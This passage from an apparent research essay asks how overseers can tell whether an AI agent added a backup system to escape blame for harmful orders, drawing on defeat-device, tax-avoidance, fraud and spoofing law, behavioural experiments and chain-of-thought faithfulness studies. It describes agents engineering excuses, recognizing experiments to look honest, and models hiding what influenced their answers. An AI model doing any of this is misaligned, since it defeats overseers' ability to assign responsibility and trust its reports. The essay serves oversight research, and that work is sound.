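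Intention still has some role. Two Nissan models switched to a less effective form of EGR when the intake air fell below 17 °C. A Nissan witness agreed that the range from 17 to 35 °C represented the test temperatures with a margin, and Cockerill thought the design came very close to a boundary device. She did not conclude that it was one, partly because the evidence about temperatures was inconsistent, and partly because noticing a similarity to the test is different from intending to copy it. She warned of "a danger of mistaking coincidence for causation". Nissan had also taken many of its settings from Renault on trust.

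The best reading is therefore that the manufacturer must have intended the device to treat the test differently, but need not have had a dishonest motive. On this reading, a court infers the intent mostly from the design and from whether anyone can explain it. Criminal law similarly distinguishes intent from motive, as in the earlier case of the man who intended to corrupt a mayor in order to expose corruption.

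### How many designs each test condemns

Cockerill also recorded what she would have found if her definition were wrong. The broader test in the table below follows the owners' reading of the law, under which a device is illegal if it makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving and no exception applies. The figures for four manufacturers are Constable's count of her findings. He does not list Ford, so its figure comes from her table of outcomes.

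| Manufacturer | Alleged devices | Illegal under the purpose test | Illegal under the broader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ford | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **38** | **2** | **13** |

The July judgment is still subject to corrections, and its parts disagree about a few devices. The judge's table alone gives Renault five devices and Nissan three, which leaves the total at 13. The difference between the two tests is also large when we count vehicles. Leigh Day (2026), the owners' solicitors, report that three of the 20 vehicles contained an illegal device under the purpose test. By the owners' reckoning, 12 would have under the broader test.

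A device can fail the other test and still pass the broader one. Mercedes's coolant device passes the broader test because the owners did not prove that it made the emission controls less effective on the road. A separate Mercedes function connected with engine noise fails only the broader test, since nobody had alleged that it recognized the official emissions test. Only the split-injection device fails both.

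The results depend heavily on the choice of test, but also on what the owners alleged and could prove and on how normal driving is defined. In her table, Cockerill ruled on test recognition for only eight of the 38 devices, since the owners did not allege it for the rest. Of the 25 devices that pass the broader test, 17 do so because the owners had not proved a loss of effectiveness. Her definition of normal driving was also narrower than theirs, covering temperatures from 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to 600 metres. On that definition she clearly condemned eight devices, and the results for a few more depend on the vehicle or on further proof.

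The engine-protection exception would have covered very few of the devices, even though Cockerill read it more broadly than the CJEU did. She held that a device could qualify by protecting either the engine or the safe operation of the car, that it could operate for most of the year, and that the existence of another technical solution did not always rule it out. But she still required an immediate risk that creates a specific hazard. Nissan feared that its more effective form of EGR would let ice form in the engine's air system. Some cars had broken down, but this happened when drivers tried to start them after freezing nights, and a cheap bumper cover solved the problem. The exception does not cover a nuisance of this kind.

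Another Nissan setting shows that reasonable engineering can fail a necessity test. The cars did not use their more effective form of EGR until the coolant reached 53 or 64 °C, depending on the model. Nissan chose these temperatures as a compromise between NOx and carbon monoxide emissions, and neither side's expert seriously criticized the result. Cockerill still thought that the engine-protection exception could not cover it. The setting was lawful under the broader legal test only because the switch also happened during the official emissions test, so a different exception applied.

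A purpose test has the opposite weakness. Nissan's software cut EGR under hard acceleration. Its engineers had designed it around the official test, but with a wide margin, and Cockerill found that it did not recognize the test. In road tests of one model, it switched EGR off for half of the time the car was in cold mode. A manufacturer that cared only about passing could deliberately do the same by making its software work well in the test and in a range of conditions around it.

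The figures show how far the two tests disagree, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for either. There is no independent record of the manufacturers' motives, so we cannot tell which of the 12 devices that fail only the broader test were evasions that the purpose test missed, and which were honest designs that the broader test wrongly caught. The 38 devices are also not a fair sample of ordinary engineering, because the owners' lawyers selected them as suspect.

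The findings may also change on appeal. The owners are seeking permission to appeal, and Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, are considering appeals too. On 7 August Constable paused the claims against the other lead manufacturers but refused to pause those against Mercedes. The trial to decide what Mercedes owes is due to begin on 26 October 2026.

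### Both tests applied to the standby

The High Court could identify the Mercedes device as evasive because its timer had no known use apart from the test. The design of version B's standby provides no such clue, because its wiring is identical to version A's.

The court's other evidence would be more useful. The court counted Mercedes's failure to explain the timer against the company, and an overseer could likewise ask the agent to explain its standby. The agent in version A could point to the crashes and the missing orders. The agent in version B could not if its servers had never failed. If they had failed, it could give the same explanation as the honest agent, so the overseer would need records of how the agent decided.

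The case is also relevant to testing the standby and the order together, as the better causal tests do. The owners argued that two devices might together amount to a defeat device even if neither did alone. Cockerill refused to consider this, because the owners had not set out that argument in advance and nobody had investigated the combined effects. Her reasons were procedural, but they suggest that a harm rule should explicitly cover combinations from the start.

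The standby would fail the CJEU's necessity test in both versions. A missing disconnection order costs the supplier a little money and puts nobody in danger, so it is not an immediate hazard. The standby also runs all year. The standby described earlier, which does not act when the agent reports that it is withholding an order on purpose, is an alternative technical solution. A backup for the ventilator itself would have a much stronger claim to necessity, though even that might fail the rule against devices that operate for most of the year.

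A milder necessity test would suit a harm rule better. It could count preventing crashes as a legitimate need, drop the limit on how often the backup may operate, and depend only on whether a practical alternative would meet the need without providing an excuse. Like the published standard suggested earlier, it would let both agents keep a standby but require them to use the alternative design. But the verdict would cover only the design, so an overseer who wanted to know whether the agent had tried to escape responsibility would still have to investigate the agent's purpose.

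## How tax, insolvency and trading law infer a purpose to evade

Taxpayers, debtors and traders seldom admit to getting round a rule, so courts infer their purpose from other evidence. An overseer investigating why an agent added a standby cannot expect a confession either, but much of the evidence courts use has a counterpart in the standby example.

### Real effects and substantial purposes

American courts can disregard a transaction that complies with the tax code but serves no real purpose except saving tax. Congress wrote this economic substance rule into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) explains that the rule, where it applies, sets two requirements. Apart from any effects on federal income tax, the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way,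 and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it.

To meet the first requirement, the standby must do something useful apart from providing an excuse, which is a question about engineering. If the supplier's servers had never crashed, the standby does almost nothing and fails the requirement, without anyone examining the agent's reasons. If they had crashed, the standby reduces missing orders in both A and B, but that effect is not enough by itself, so the overseer must also decide whether reliability was a substantial purpose. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) cites a 2001 appeal involving the delivery company UPS for the principle that courts must disregard even a transaction with economic effects if it has no business purpose and its motive is tax avoidance.

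Requiring both also catches some honest failures. An engineer might install a standby in good faith and later find that it never takes over when needed. That standby would not meet the requirement, because it has no effect.

How much that matters depends on the consequences. The basic remedy in tax is to ignore the offending steps. An overseer could similarly apply the but-for test as if the standby did not exist, and the agent's order would then count as the cause of the loss of power. An honest agent would keep its backup and lose only an excuse it never wanted. Congress also added a penalty of 20 per cent, which rises to 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Good faith is generally no defence. A harm rule should allow a good-faith defence, but it could usefully copy the lower rate for disclosure. If an agent warns its supervisors that a standby will defeat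 the but-for test, they can change the design or the test before anyone is hurt.

The result can also depend on how many steps a court examines together. In 2018 the telecommunications group Liberty Global used a series of transactions to exploit a gap between the starting dates of two new tax provisions, and claimed a $2.4 billion deduction. The trial court held that one step's non-tax benefits, even if substantial, would not give "the entire scheme" a non-tax purpose, as Tax Controversy 360's *Section 7701(o)* reports. In April 2026 a divided panel of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the deduction was invalid and upheld a 40 per cent penalty.

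The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also divides transactions up. According to The Tax Adviser (2015), if a series includes a tax-motivated step that is unnecessary for the non-tax goal, the IRS will examine that step separately. This seems the right approach to the standby, because collecting debts is a legitimate purpose of the disconnection system as a whole and would justify almost any backup inside it. But an overseer who may combine or separate steps at will can usually find some grouping with a bad purpose, so a harm rule should specify in advance how steps are grouped.

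Critics of the *Liberty Global* decision object mainly to its vagueness. The statute applies only to transactions to which the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the statute. According to the law firm Proskauer, the majority found the doctrine relevant when a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". When the Tenth Circuit (2026) refused to rehear the case in August, the dissenting judge repeated his objection that this test gives too much deference to courts and the government, when taxpayers need clarity.

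*Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority and calls the company's steps farcical. A test based on what Congress intended can also protect taxpayers. In the 1934 appeal in *Gregory*, the case the doctrine comes from, the court said that an elaborate scheme to avoid tax would not matter if the statute was meant to allow the result.

Honest taxpayers still bear a burden. In a pending case, the IRS is seeking a 40 per cent penalty against a taxpayer for using a default option that the tax code provides. Preng and his co-authors advise people who rely on such options to document their non-tax purposes where practical.

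### One purpose among several

Under the American rule, a transaction with a substantial business purpose can stand even if the taxpayer also wanted to save tax. Under the principal purpose test in many tax treaties, however, a taxpayer with good business reasons can still lose a tax benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement.

The Court of Appeal in London considered a similar clause in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026). Burlington, an Irish company, had bought a debt claim against the insolvent London arm of Lehman Brothers from a company in the Cayman Islands. The claim carried about £90.8 million in interest, which a treaty between the UK and Ireland exempts from British tax when an Irish resident owns it. The exemption does not apply if one of the main purposes of the purchase was "to take advantage of" it. HM Revenue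 and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, refused to repay about £18.1 million in tax.

HMRC argued that the purchase would have been unprofitable without the exemption, so obtaining the exemption must have been a main purpose. This applies the excuse-removal test to tax, but the court did not decide whether the argument was right. It held that taking advantage of a treaty means using it contrary to its object and purpose, and that Burlington had used this one as intended (Singh, 2026, *HMRC's appeal dismissed*). Lady Justice Falk added that when a treaty specifically grants a tax advantage, its drafters cannot have meant a purpose rule to remove that advantage whenever it is part of a deal's economics.

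Her remark points to a weakness in the excuse-removal test. When a deal is barely worth doing, removing any small benefit will stop it. Suppose a standby costs 2, as in the earlier calculation, and is worth 1.9 for reliability and 0.2 as an excuse. The agent builds it for a net gain of 0.1 but would not build it without the excuse. The standby fails the test even though reliability provides over 90 per cent of its value.

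The court's approach, applied to a harm rule, would be to ask whether the rule's drafters meant to excuse someone in the agent's position. They probably did not mean to excuse an agent that creates its own substitute.

Under the British general anti-abuse rule, in the *Finance Act 2013* (2013), it must first be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Even then, the arrangement is abusive only if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks the arrangement unreasonable cannot find it abusive if another reasonable person could disagree.

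Under the *Finance Act 2013*, contrived or abnormal steps count against the taxpayer, as does an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. It counts in the taxpayer's favour if they followed an established practice that HMRC had accepted. HMRC must prove the abuse.

Parliament kept the rule narrow on purpose. HMRC's guidance (2018) recounts that a study group had recommended a rule aimed only at abusive schemes, and the government feared that a broader one would make business less certain. A narrow rule will miss some evasion. In version B, if the servers had crashed, a reasonable engineer could easily defend the standby, so the agent would probably pass despite its motive. Version C would be harder to defend because erasing the record is an abnormal step.

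The three tax rules would treat an agent that wanted both reliability and an excuse differently:

| Rule | Effect of a mixed motive | Standby added for both reasons, after real crashes |
|---|---|---|
| US economic substance rule | A substantial good purpose is enough if the effects are also real | Probably passes |
| Treaty purpose tests | One bad main purpose can be enough | Fails, unless the rule's authors meant to allow the excuse |
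| UK general anti-abuse rule | A bad main purpose is necessary but not enough | Passes if a reasonable engineer could defend it |

### Badges of fraud, and a test without intent

People who expect to lose a lawsuit sometimes give their property to a relative to keep it from creditors. An English statute of 1571 let courts undo such transfers, and American law still follows it. The main modern version is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014), a model statute for the states.

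The Act gives creditors two ways to challenge a transfer. The first requires them to prove that the debtor made it with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Direct proof of intent is rare, so courts rely on suspicious circumstances known as badges of fraud. The Act lists eleven, some of which come from a 1601 case. Several are easy to turn into questions about the standby.

| Badge of fraud | Question about the standby |
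|---|---|
| A creditor had sued the debtor or threatened to | Did the agent add the standby just after learning the rule, or after an inquiry began? |
| The debtor kept control of the property | Could the agent still switch the contractor's system on and off? |
| The transfer went to an insider | Is the contractor's system really another copy of the agent? |
| The debtor concealed the transfer | Did the agent hide the standby from its supervisors? |
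| The debtor received too little in return | Did the standby prevent too few failures to justify its cost? |

No badge creates a presumption of guilt, and courts must also consider evidence in the debtor's favour. In *Lumpkins v. McPhee*, a 1955 New Mexico case, a daughter transferred all her assets to her mother. The court found this suspicious but upheld the transfer because the mother had paid full value and taken possession. Courts also cannot simply count the badges. McLane Middleton's *May I See Your Badge(s)?* quotes a bankruptcy judge who wrote that weighing them "is not a mathematical exercise".

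Timing can matter a great deal. In some states, business owners can make their assets harder for personal creditors to seize by forming a limited liability company. According to the Uniform Law Commission, the transfer stands if they form the company when nobody expects trouble, but a court should normally undo it if they reorganize an existing business this way to gain this protection when personal liability threatens.

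A standby that the agent added just after learning the rule is suspicious for the same reason. But an outage that injures someone may both prompt an inquiry and give the agent a good engineering reason to add a standby, so the timing alone proves little. The timing is stronger evidence if the agent did nothing after similar outages in the past.

"Actual intent" also means less than it seems to. Every secured loan makes it harder for the borrower's other creditors to collect, and a rational borrower knows this. The Commission therefore concludes that the borrower's state of mind cannot separate lawful loans from unlawful ones. Courts must ultimately decide whether a transaction "unacceptably contravenes norms of creditors' rights".

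That standard is vague, and not every state has accepted the Commission's account of it. Arkansas adopted the Act in 2017 but declared that this part of the commentary did not represent its law. The Commission defends the provision as a last resort against ingenious debtors, and points out that legislatures can authorize particular devices. A published standard for backups, like the one suggested earlier, could likewise authorize particular backups under a harm rule.

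Creditors do not have to prove intent on the second route. A court can undo a transfer if the debtor did not receive reasonably equivalent value and at least one of these conditions also held: the debtor was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result, it kept too few assets for its business, or it should have known that it would be unable to pay its debts as they came due.

The law keeps both routes because each covers cases the other misses. An insolvent man who gives his savings to his daughter out of affection hurts his creditors as much as a schemer would, and the second route covers him without any argument about his motives. Only the intent route covers a debtor who receives a fair price but puts the money out of creditors' reach. In *Cioli v. Kenourgios*, a debtor sold everything for an adequate price and shipped the proceeds abroad, and a California court undid the sale.

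The objective route also makes the law more predictable. Courts in different states had given the badges very different weight, so the drafters of a 1918 model statute made certain combinations of facts conclusive. This strictness is easier to accept because courts undo the transfer without punishing the debtor, and a recipient who gave fair value in good faith has a defence.

A harm rule could have an objective route too. Instead of value, overseers would check whether the standby prevents enough failures to justify its cost. Instead of solvency, they would check whether anyone would still be answerable for a mistaken disconnection once the standby was running. If the answer to both is no, they could remove the standby, or ignore it when they apply the but-for test, without accusing the agent of anything. This would catch many useless backups that a purpose test misses because the agent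 adds them out of a habit it learned in training. Like the earlier test of costs and benefits, it would miss version B if the servers had crashed, and overseers would then have to go back to the badges.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing is placing orders to move a market without wanting anyone to accept them. Congress banned it in 2010 and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

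Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used software to spoof the market for about ten weeks in 2011. To sell copper futures above the market price, his program placed a small sell order, then much larger buy orders at rising prices. The buy orders looked like strong demand, so the price rose until another trader accepted the small order. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy the futures back more cheaply. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times.

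A jury convicted Coscia, and the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the verdict. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, relied on both the program's design and its results. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when another trader filled part of a large order or the small order was complete. Its designer testified that Coscia had wanted it to act "like a decoy". On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of his small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation conditions, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." As with the Mercedes timer, the lack of a good explanation for a feature counted against the person who had requested it.

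Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished him from them. Judge Ripple answered that honest traders want their orders filled and cancel them only if something else happens first. For example, a trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order wants all of it filled immediately and cancels if that is impossible, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders filled.

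The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because Coscia's program also cancelled orders only under certain conditions. Together, those conditions left a large order almost no chance of being filled, which revealed his intent. Comparing his orders with one another was also more revealing than his overall cancellation rate. An exchange's compliance director testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

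Coscia also called the ban too vague. Ripple replied that someone whose conduct clearly falls within a ban cannot complain that it might be unclear to others, and that prosecutors must prove the trader's intent at the moment of placing the order. That requirement gives honest traders some protection, but juries may infer intent from trading statistics, so honest traders would want judges to tell juries that good faith is a defence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that, after a 2025 spoofing decision by the same court, appeal judges effectively cannot review a trial judge's failure to give that instruction.

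To apply the spoofing test to the standby, we check whether the agent ever meant the backup to act. If the contractor's system always stood down just before sending an order, it would be a decoy and would provide no excuse. The standby in version B really works, so it passes this test, as version A's does.

Comparing an agent's choices across many orders is more promising. An honest designer adds backups where a missing order would do serious harm, whereas an evasive one adds them where sending an order could bring blame. Suppose the agent also sends orders to reconnect customers who have paid. A missing disconnection order loses the supplier a little money, while a missing reconnection order leaves a household without power. If both kinds go missing equally often and the agent backs up only disconnections, that choice needs an explanation. An agent that expected this comparison could back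 up both kinds to look honest, though its customers would then be reconnected more reliably.

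## Experiments that take the excuse away

An overseer who compares an agent's past choices has to rely on those choices happening to differ in a useful way, but an experimenter can make them differ. The experimenter offers a choice with an excuse available, offers the same choice without the excuse, and attributes any change in behaviour to the excuse. Economists have used this method on people for about twenty years, and Ward and colleagues have tried something similar on AI systems. The method works only if the experimenter removes nothing but the excuse and keeps everything else the same, which is difficult.

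### Choosing not to know

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006). One participant chose between two ways of splitting money with a stranger: $6 for the chooser and $1 for the stranger, or $5 each. When choosers could see both amounts, 26 per cent took the $6. In another version, they could see only their own amounts. The $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for the stranger, and choosers could find out which by clicking a button. About half didn't click. When taking the $6 did leave the stranger with $1, 63 per cent took it, including everyone who had not looked.

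Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. But people may have stayed ignorant only to avoid the effort of clicking the button. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. Selfish choices still rose from 22 to 78 per cent. The sample was only 54 students, half of whom received money without making a choice, so the exact percentages mean little.

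In another version of the original experiment, two people shared the decision, and a third received the low payment only if both chose selfishly. According to an economics blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), each of the two was much more likely to be selfish than someone choosing alone. Either could have guaranteed a fair split, so when both were selfish, each was a but-for cause of the unfair result, and the but-for test would have excused neither. People can evidently act on an excuse that no rule gives them, so an experiment that removes only the official excuse may leave a private one in place.

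These comparisons can also exaggerate the effect of the excuse. People may leave a button alone because they are lazy, inattentive or confused. To allow for this, Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, repeated the choice but gave the chooser's share to another stranger. Choosers then had nothing to gain from the selfish option and needed no excuse for it.

In one of the four studies, 72 per cent of choosers avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 55 per cent avoided it when it was not. The excuse therefore explains about 17 points, or 24 per cent of the avoidance. A common method, which compares the 72 per cent with the 32 per cent who chose selfishly when they knew all the payments, would have attributed 40 points, or 56 per cent, to the excuse. Across the four studies, with 4,626 participants in total, the wish to avoid looking or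 feeling selfish explained between 19 and 34 per cent of the avoidance.

The layout of the question had an effect of similar size. In a version where choosers earned the same whatever they did, 47 per cent avoided the information. When Exley and Kessler made choosers say whether they wanted to see it, only 25 per cent avoided it.

### When nobody is decisive

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment in which overdetermination supplies the excuse. Each of 124 participants decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse gassed, or to take nothing and let it live. Another 128 got the same offer in groups of eight, but if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. (Laboratories would have gassed these surplus mice anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards, so they could not use it as an excuse.)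 Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, and every group lost all its mice.

The result was similar when Falk and colleagues replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups. When participants made the choice a second time, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

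In both experiments, people who thought they were unlikely to be decisive took the money more often. They might have adopted that belief to justify themselves, but 87 outsiders, who had nothing to justify, gave similar estimates for the charity experiment.

It is less clear that the group gave people an excuse, because someone who cared only about consequences would sincerely make the same choice. In Falk and colleagues' model, c is how bad a person thinks the deaths are relative to losing €10, and p is the probability that nobody else in the group takes the money. Refusing saves the mice only if nobody else takes the money, so a person who weighs consequences takes it if c is at most 1/p. Someone deciding alone has p = 1 and takes it only if c is 1 or less. In a group where p is 10 per cent, the same person takes it even if they think the deaths are ten times as bad as losing €10.

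A version in which 240 people chose in sequence, each knowing what earlier members of the group had done, supports the sincere reading. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, refusing the money could no longer help anyone. About 95 per cent of the people who chose afterwards took it, compared with about 32 per cent of those who could still save the donation.

An agent that reasoned like this would be dangerous if it had a reliable standby. Suppose the standby works 95 per cent of the time, so the agent's refusal would prevent the harm in only 5 per cent of cases. The agent would send a harmful order for a benefit worth 1, even if it valued avoiding the harm at 20. Without the standby, it would send the order only if it valued avoiding the harm at 1 or less. Even the agent in version A, which added its standby honestly, could later become more willing to send a doubtful order because the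 standby is there. An overseer should therefore test both whether an agent makes excuses and whether it uses them.

Not everyone uses such excuses. Among people who were certain that their choice would make no difference, just under 18 per cent still refused the money, both with the mice and with the charity. These groups were small, but the refusals suggest that some people follow a rule against taking part, whatever others do.

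### Making the excuse oneself

Participants in those experiments used excuses that somebody else had built, but Falk and Szech (2016), in an earlier version of *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, let people build their own. Each of 110 participants chose the probability that a mouse would die, from 0 to 100 per cent, and received that percentage of €20. Anyone who chose a probability other than 0 or 100 per cent never learned whether the mouse died.

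Of the 110 people, 31.8 per cent chose a figure in between. They took 42 seconds on average to decide, compared with 26 to 30 seconds for the others, and reported more remorse than people who chose certain death. Only 30.9 per cent saved the mouse for certain. In a separate group, who could only accept or refuse a certain death at various prices, 42.7 per cent saved the mouse when the price was €20.

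Falk and Szech take this as evidence that some people like to create uncertainty about whether they did harm. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between the two groups is only weakly significant and the groups answered questions in different formats. A 30 per cent risk of death is also better than certain death, so people may have chosen it as a compromise rather than to obscure whether they did harm. The agent in version B makes no such compromise, because its standby does nothing to protect the household. An experiment closer to version B would let people pay to change who appears responsible without changing the harm.

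### Whom people blame when an AI system takes part

An engineered excuse is useful only if the overseers accept it, and human overseers may not judge causation by the but-for test. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (March 2026) gave people stories in which a user and an AI system together caused a theft from bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses.

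In a study of about 160 people, the ratings depended on who had decided to steal. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, participants rated the user 82 and the system 62. When the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack, they rated the user 51 and the system 80. These ratings did not change significantly when the system also chose the goal.

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the losses would have been without the user, and how likely without the system. In the story where the user ordered the hacking, the two answers did not differ significantly, although the causal ratings were 20 points apart. People who applied only a but-for test would not have rated the user and the system so differently.

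Some of the results suggest excuses that might work better on human overseers than a standby would. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause. An agent that persuaded an employee to send the disconnection order might therefore escape much of the blame. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI system, so involving another company may reduce an agent's blame less than that of the person using it. But in these stories each step led to the next, with no backup in reserve, so we cannot tell whether people would accept the standby as an excuse.

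### Guaranteeing the outcome for an AI system

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition turns the excuse-removal method into a general test of intention. The system intended an outcome if its policy in the original situation differs from its policy in the same situation with that outcome guaranteed. As before, the guarantee must include nothing superfluous. The experimenter does not need to know the system's goals or inspect its internal workings.

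The CoinRun experiments show why this helps separate versions A and B. The agent described earlier ignored a coin directly in front of it. Researchers trained another agent on levels with coins in many different places. On an ordinary level, where the coin is at the far right, both agents run there and get it. But the second agent no longer heads for the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it. Moving the coin reveals that the two agents have different purposes.

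Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 advised calling the emergency number and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit when the user asked for breakfast ideas, but not when the user had already suggested a banana. It still hinted when the user suggested an apple, which rules out the possibility that any mention of fruit would have stopped the hints.

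The explosives translation described earlier, where the definition ascribes to GPT-4 an intention that hardly anyone would accept, had no such control. GPT-4 refused once the user claimed to know how to make C-4. A third prompt could have named C-4 without the user claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 had refused that too, we would know that the name was enough to change its behaviour, even without the claim that the user already had the knowledge.

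These are single exchanges with a model from 2023, and the experimenters had to judge for themselves whether an answer had changed in meaning. The exchanges demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about what any current agent would do.

### An experiment on the standby

To apply the method to the standby, an experimenter could put an agent in charge of a simulated electricity supplier, show it the server logs and the harm rule, and let it decide whether to pay for a standby. In one condition, the rule uses the but-for test. In the other, the agent is responsible for any harmful order it sends, however the servers are wired. An agent like the one in version A should pay for the standby in both conditions. If its servers never crashed, an agent like the one in version B should pay for it only under the but-for test.

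The second rule should be worded to remove the excuse without adding new liability. If it also made the agent responsible for orders the contractor's system sent by mistake, an honest agent would have a good reason not to build a standby. To check the wording, the experimenter could add a third condition in which nobody will hold the agent responsible whether or not it builds a standby. An agent that wanted only an excuse would not need the standby there either, but an honest agent that had misread the stricter rule would build it again.

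Repeating a choice is easier with software than with people. The preprint *Wigglers and the Willing* tested the same people, 376 in Colombia and 274 in the United States, on several versions of a choice about money. A sizable minority exploited plausible deniability. But people can remember earlier versions and try to be consistent. An experimenter can give each version to a fresh copy of an agent, with no memory of the other versions. Copies given the same version will not always make the same choice, so each version needs many runs.

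This also allows an overseer to investigate a standby that already exists. If the supplier has saved the agent's earlier state, the overseer can restore the agent to the moment before it decided and change the rule. How reliable the result is depends on how complete the saved state is. If the copy lacks a message that the original agent had read, it may choose differently for that reason.

### Separating two sufficient motives

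An experiment that only removes the excuse will miss an agent that would build the standby for either reliability or an excuse. The experimenter can catch this agent by also varying whether the servers crash. The first four rows of the table show this test for the four cases calculated earlier, in which a standby costs 2. Every agent in the table builds a standby when there are both outages and an excuse.

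| Why the agent builds a standby | Outages, no excuse | Excuse, no outages | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (case 1) | Builds | Does not build | Does not build |
| The excuse (case 2) | Does not build | Builds | Does not build |
| Needs both benefits (case 3) | Does not build | Does not build | Does not build |
| Either benefit is enough (case 4) | Builds | Builds | Does not build |
| Habit from training | Builds | Builds | Builds |

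Cases 1 and 4 differ only when there is an excuse but no outages, because only the agent in case 4 pays to back up servers that never fail.

The last column shows which agents add backups out of habit, but not whether the habit came from penalties based on the but-for test or from training on a lot of good engineering in which everything had a backup.

The price of the standby also matters, because an agent that likes the excuse only slightly may still build a cheap standby. The experimenter can raise the price until the agent stops building. The highest price the agent pays when there are no outages estimates what the excuse is worth to it. Falk and Szech used a similar method with the group that chose at various prices, offering 20 amounts from €2.50 to €50 for the death of a mouse.

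### Other reasons for a change in behaviour

A new sentence about responsibility may affect an agent for reasons unrelated to the excuse, much as the word "C-4" may have affected GPT-4. It might, for instance, make the agent more cautious about spending money. Exley and Kessler handled this problem by repeating the choice where an excuse had no value. Similarly, the agent here could also decide whether to back up its requests for meter readings, which cannot cut anybody off.

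In an invented example, the stricter rule lowers the share of runs in which the agent backs up disconnection orders from 80 to 50 per cent, and the share in which it backs up meter readings from 80 to 65 per cent. The 15-point fall for meter readings cannot be due to removing the excuse. If the rule's wording has the same effect on both kinds of request, removing the excuse accounts for only 15 of the 30 points for disconnections. Without the meter readings, an experimenter would have attributed all 30 points to it.

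The agent may also recognize the experiment, since a rule that mentions backups and blame in one sentence is a strong hint. An evasive agent that noticed could build only backups it could defend, in every condition, and the experimenter would see no difference between conditions. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence of honesty, but a difference that remains after the controls is much better evidence of evasion, because an honest agent has no reason to produce one.

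The experimenter could make the test less obvious by putting the rule in a long policy document and varying other clauses too. A supplier that runs many agents could test them in ordinary operation by introducing the stricter rule in some regions before others and counting the new standbys in each. Testing the stricter rule this way would be safe, but the condition in which nobody holds the agent responsible should be tested only in simulation.

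The experiment would work only if the agents believed their overseers would apply the new rule. An agent that expected them to keep using the but-for test, whatever the policy document said, would still build standbys in every region and so would look honest.

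## What an AI system's records show about its purpose

An overseer cannot always repeat an agent's decision under a different rule. After a real incident, the overseer may have only records: the agent's written reasoning, its design notes and messages, the system's logs, and the times of the agent's changes. If these show why the agent added its standby, the overseer can tell version A from version B without an experiment. But the agent wrote many of these records, and it may have acted for a different reason than the one it gave.

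### Reasons that models leave out

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is faithful if the steps match the process that produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the answer and an answer key that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and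 DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

In another experiment, training rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow them over 99 per cent of the time, but in five of six environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Agents that learned in training to add backups, as in the earlier example, might likewise write only about reliability.

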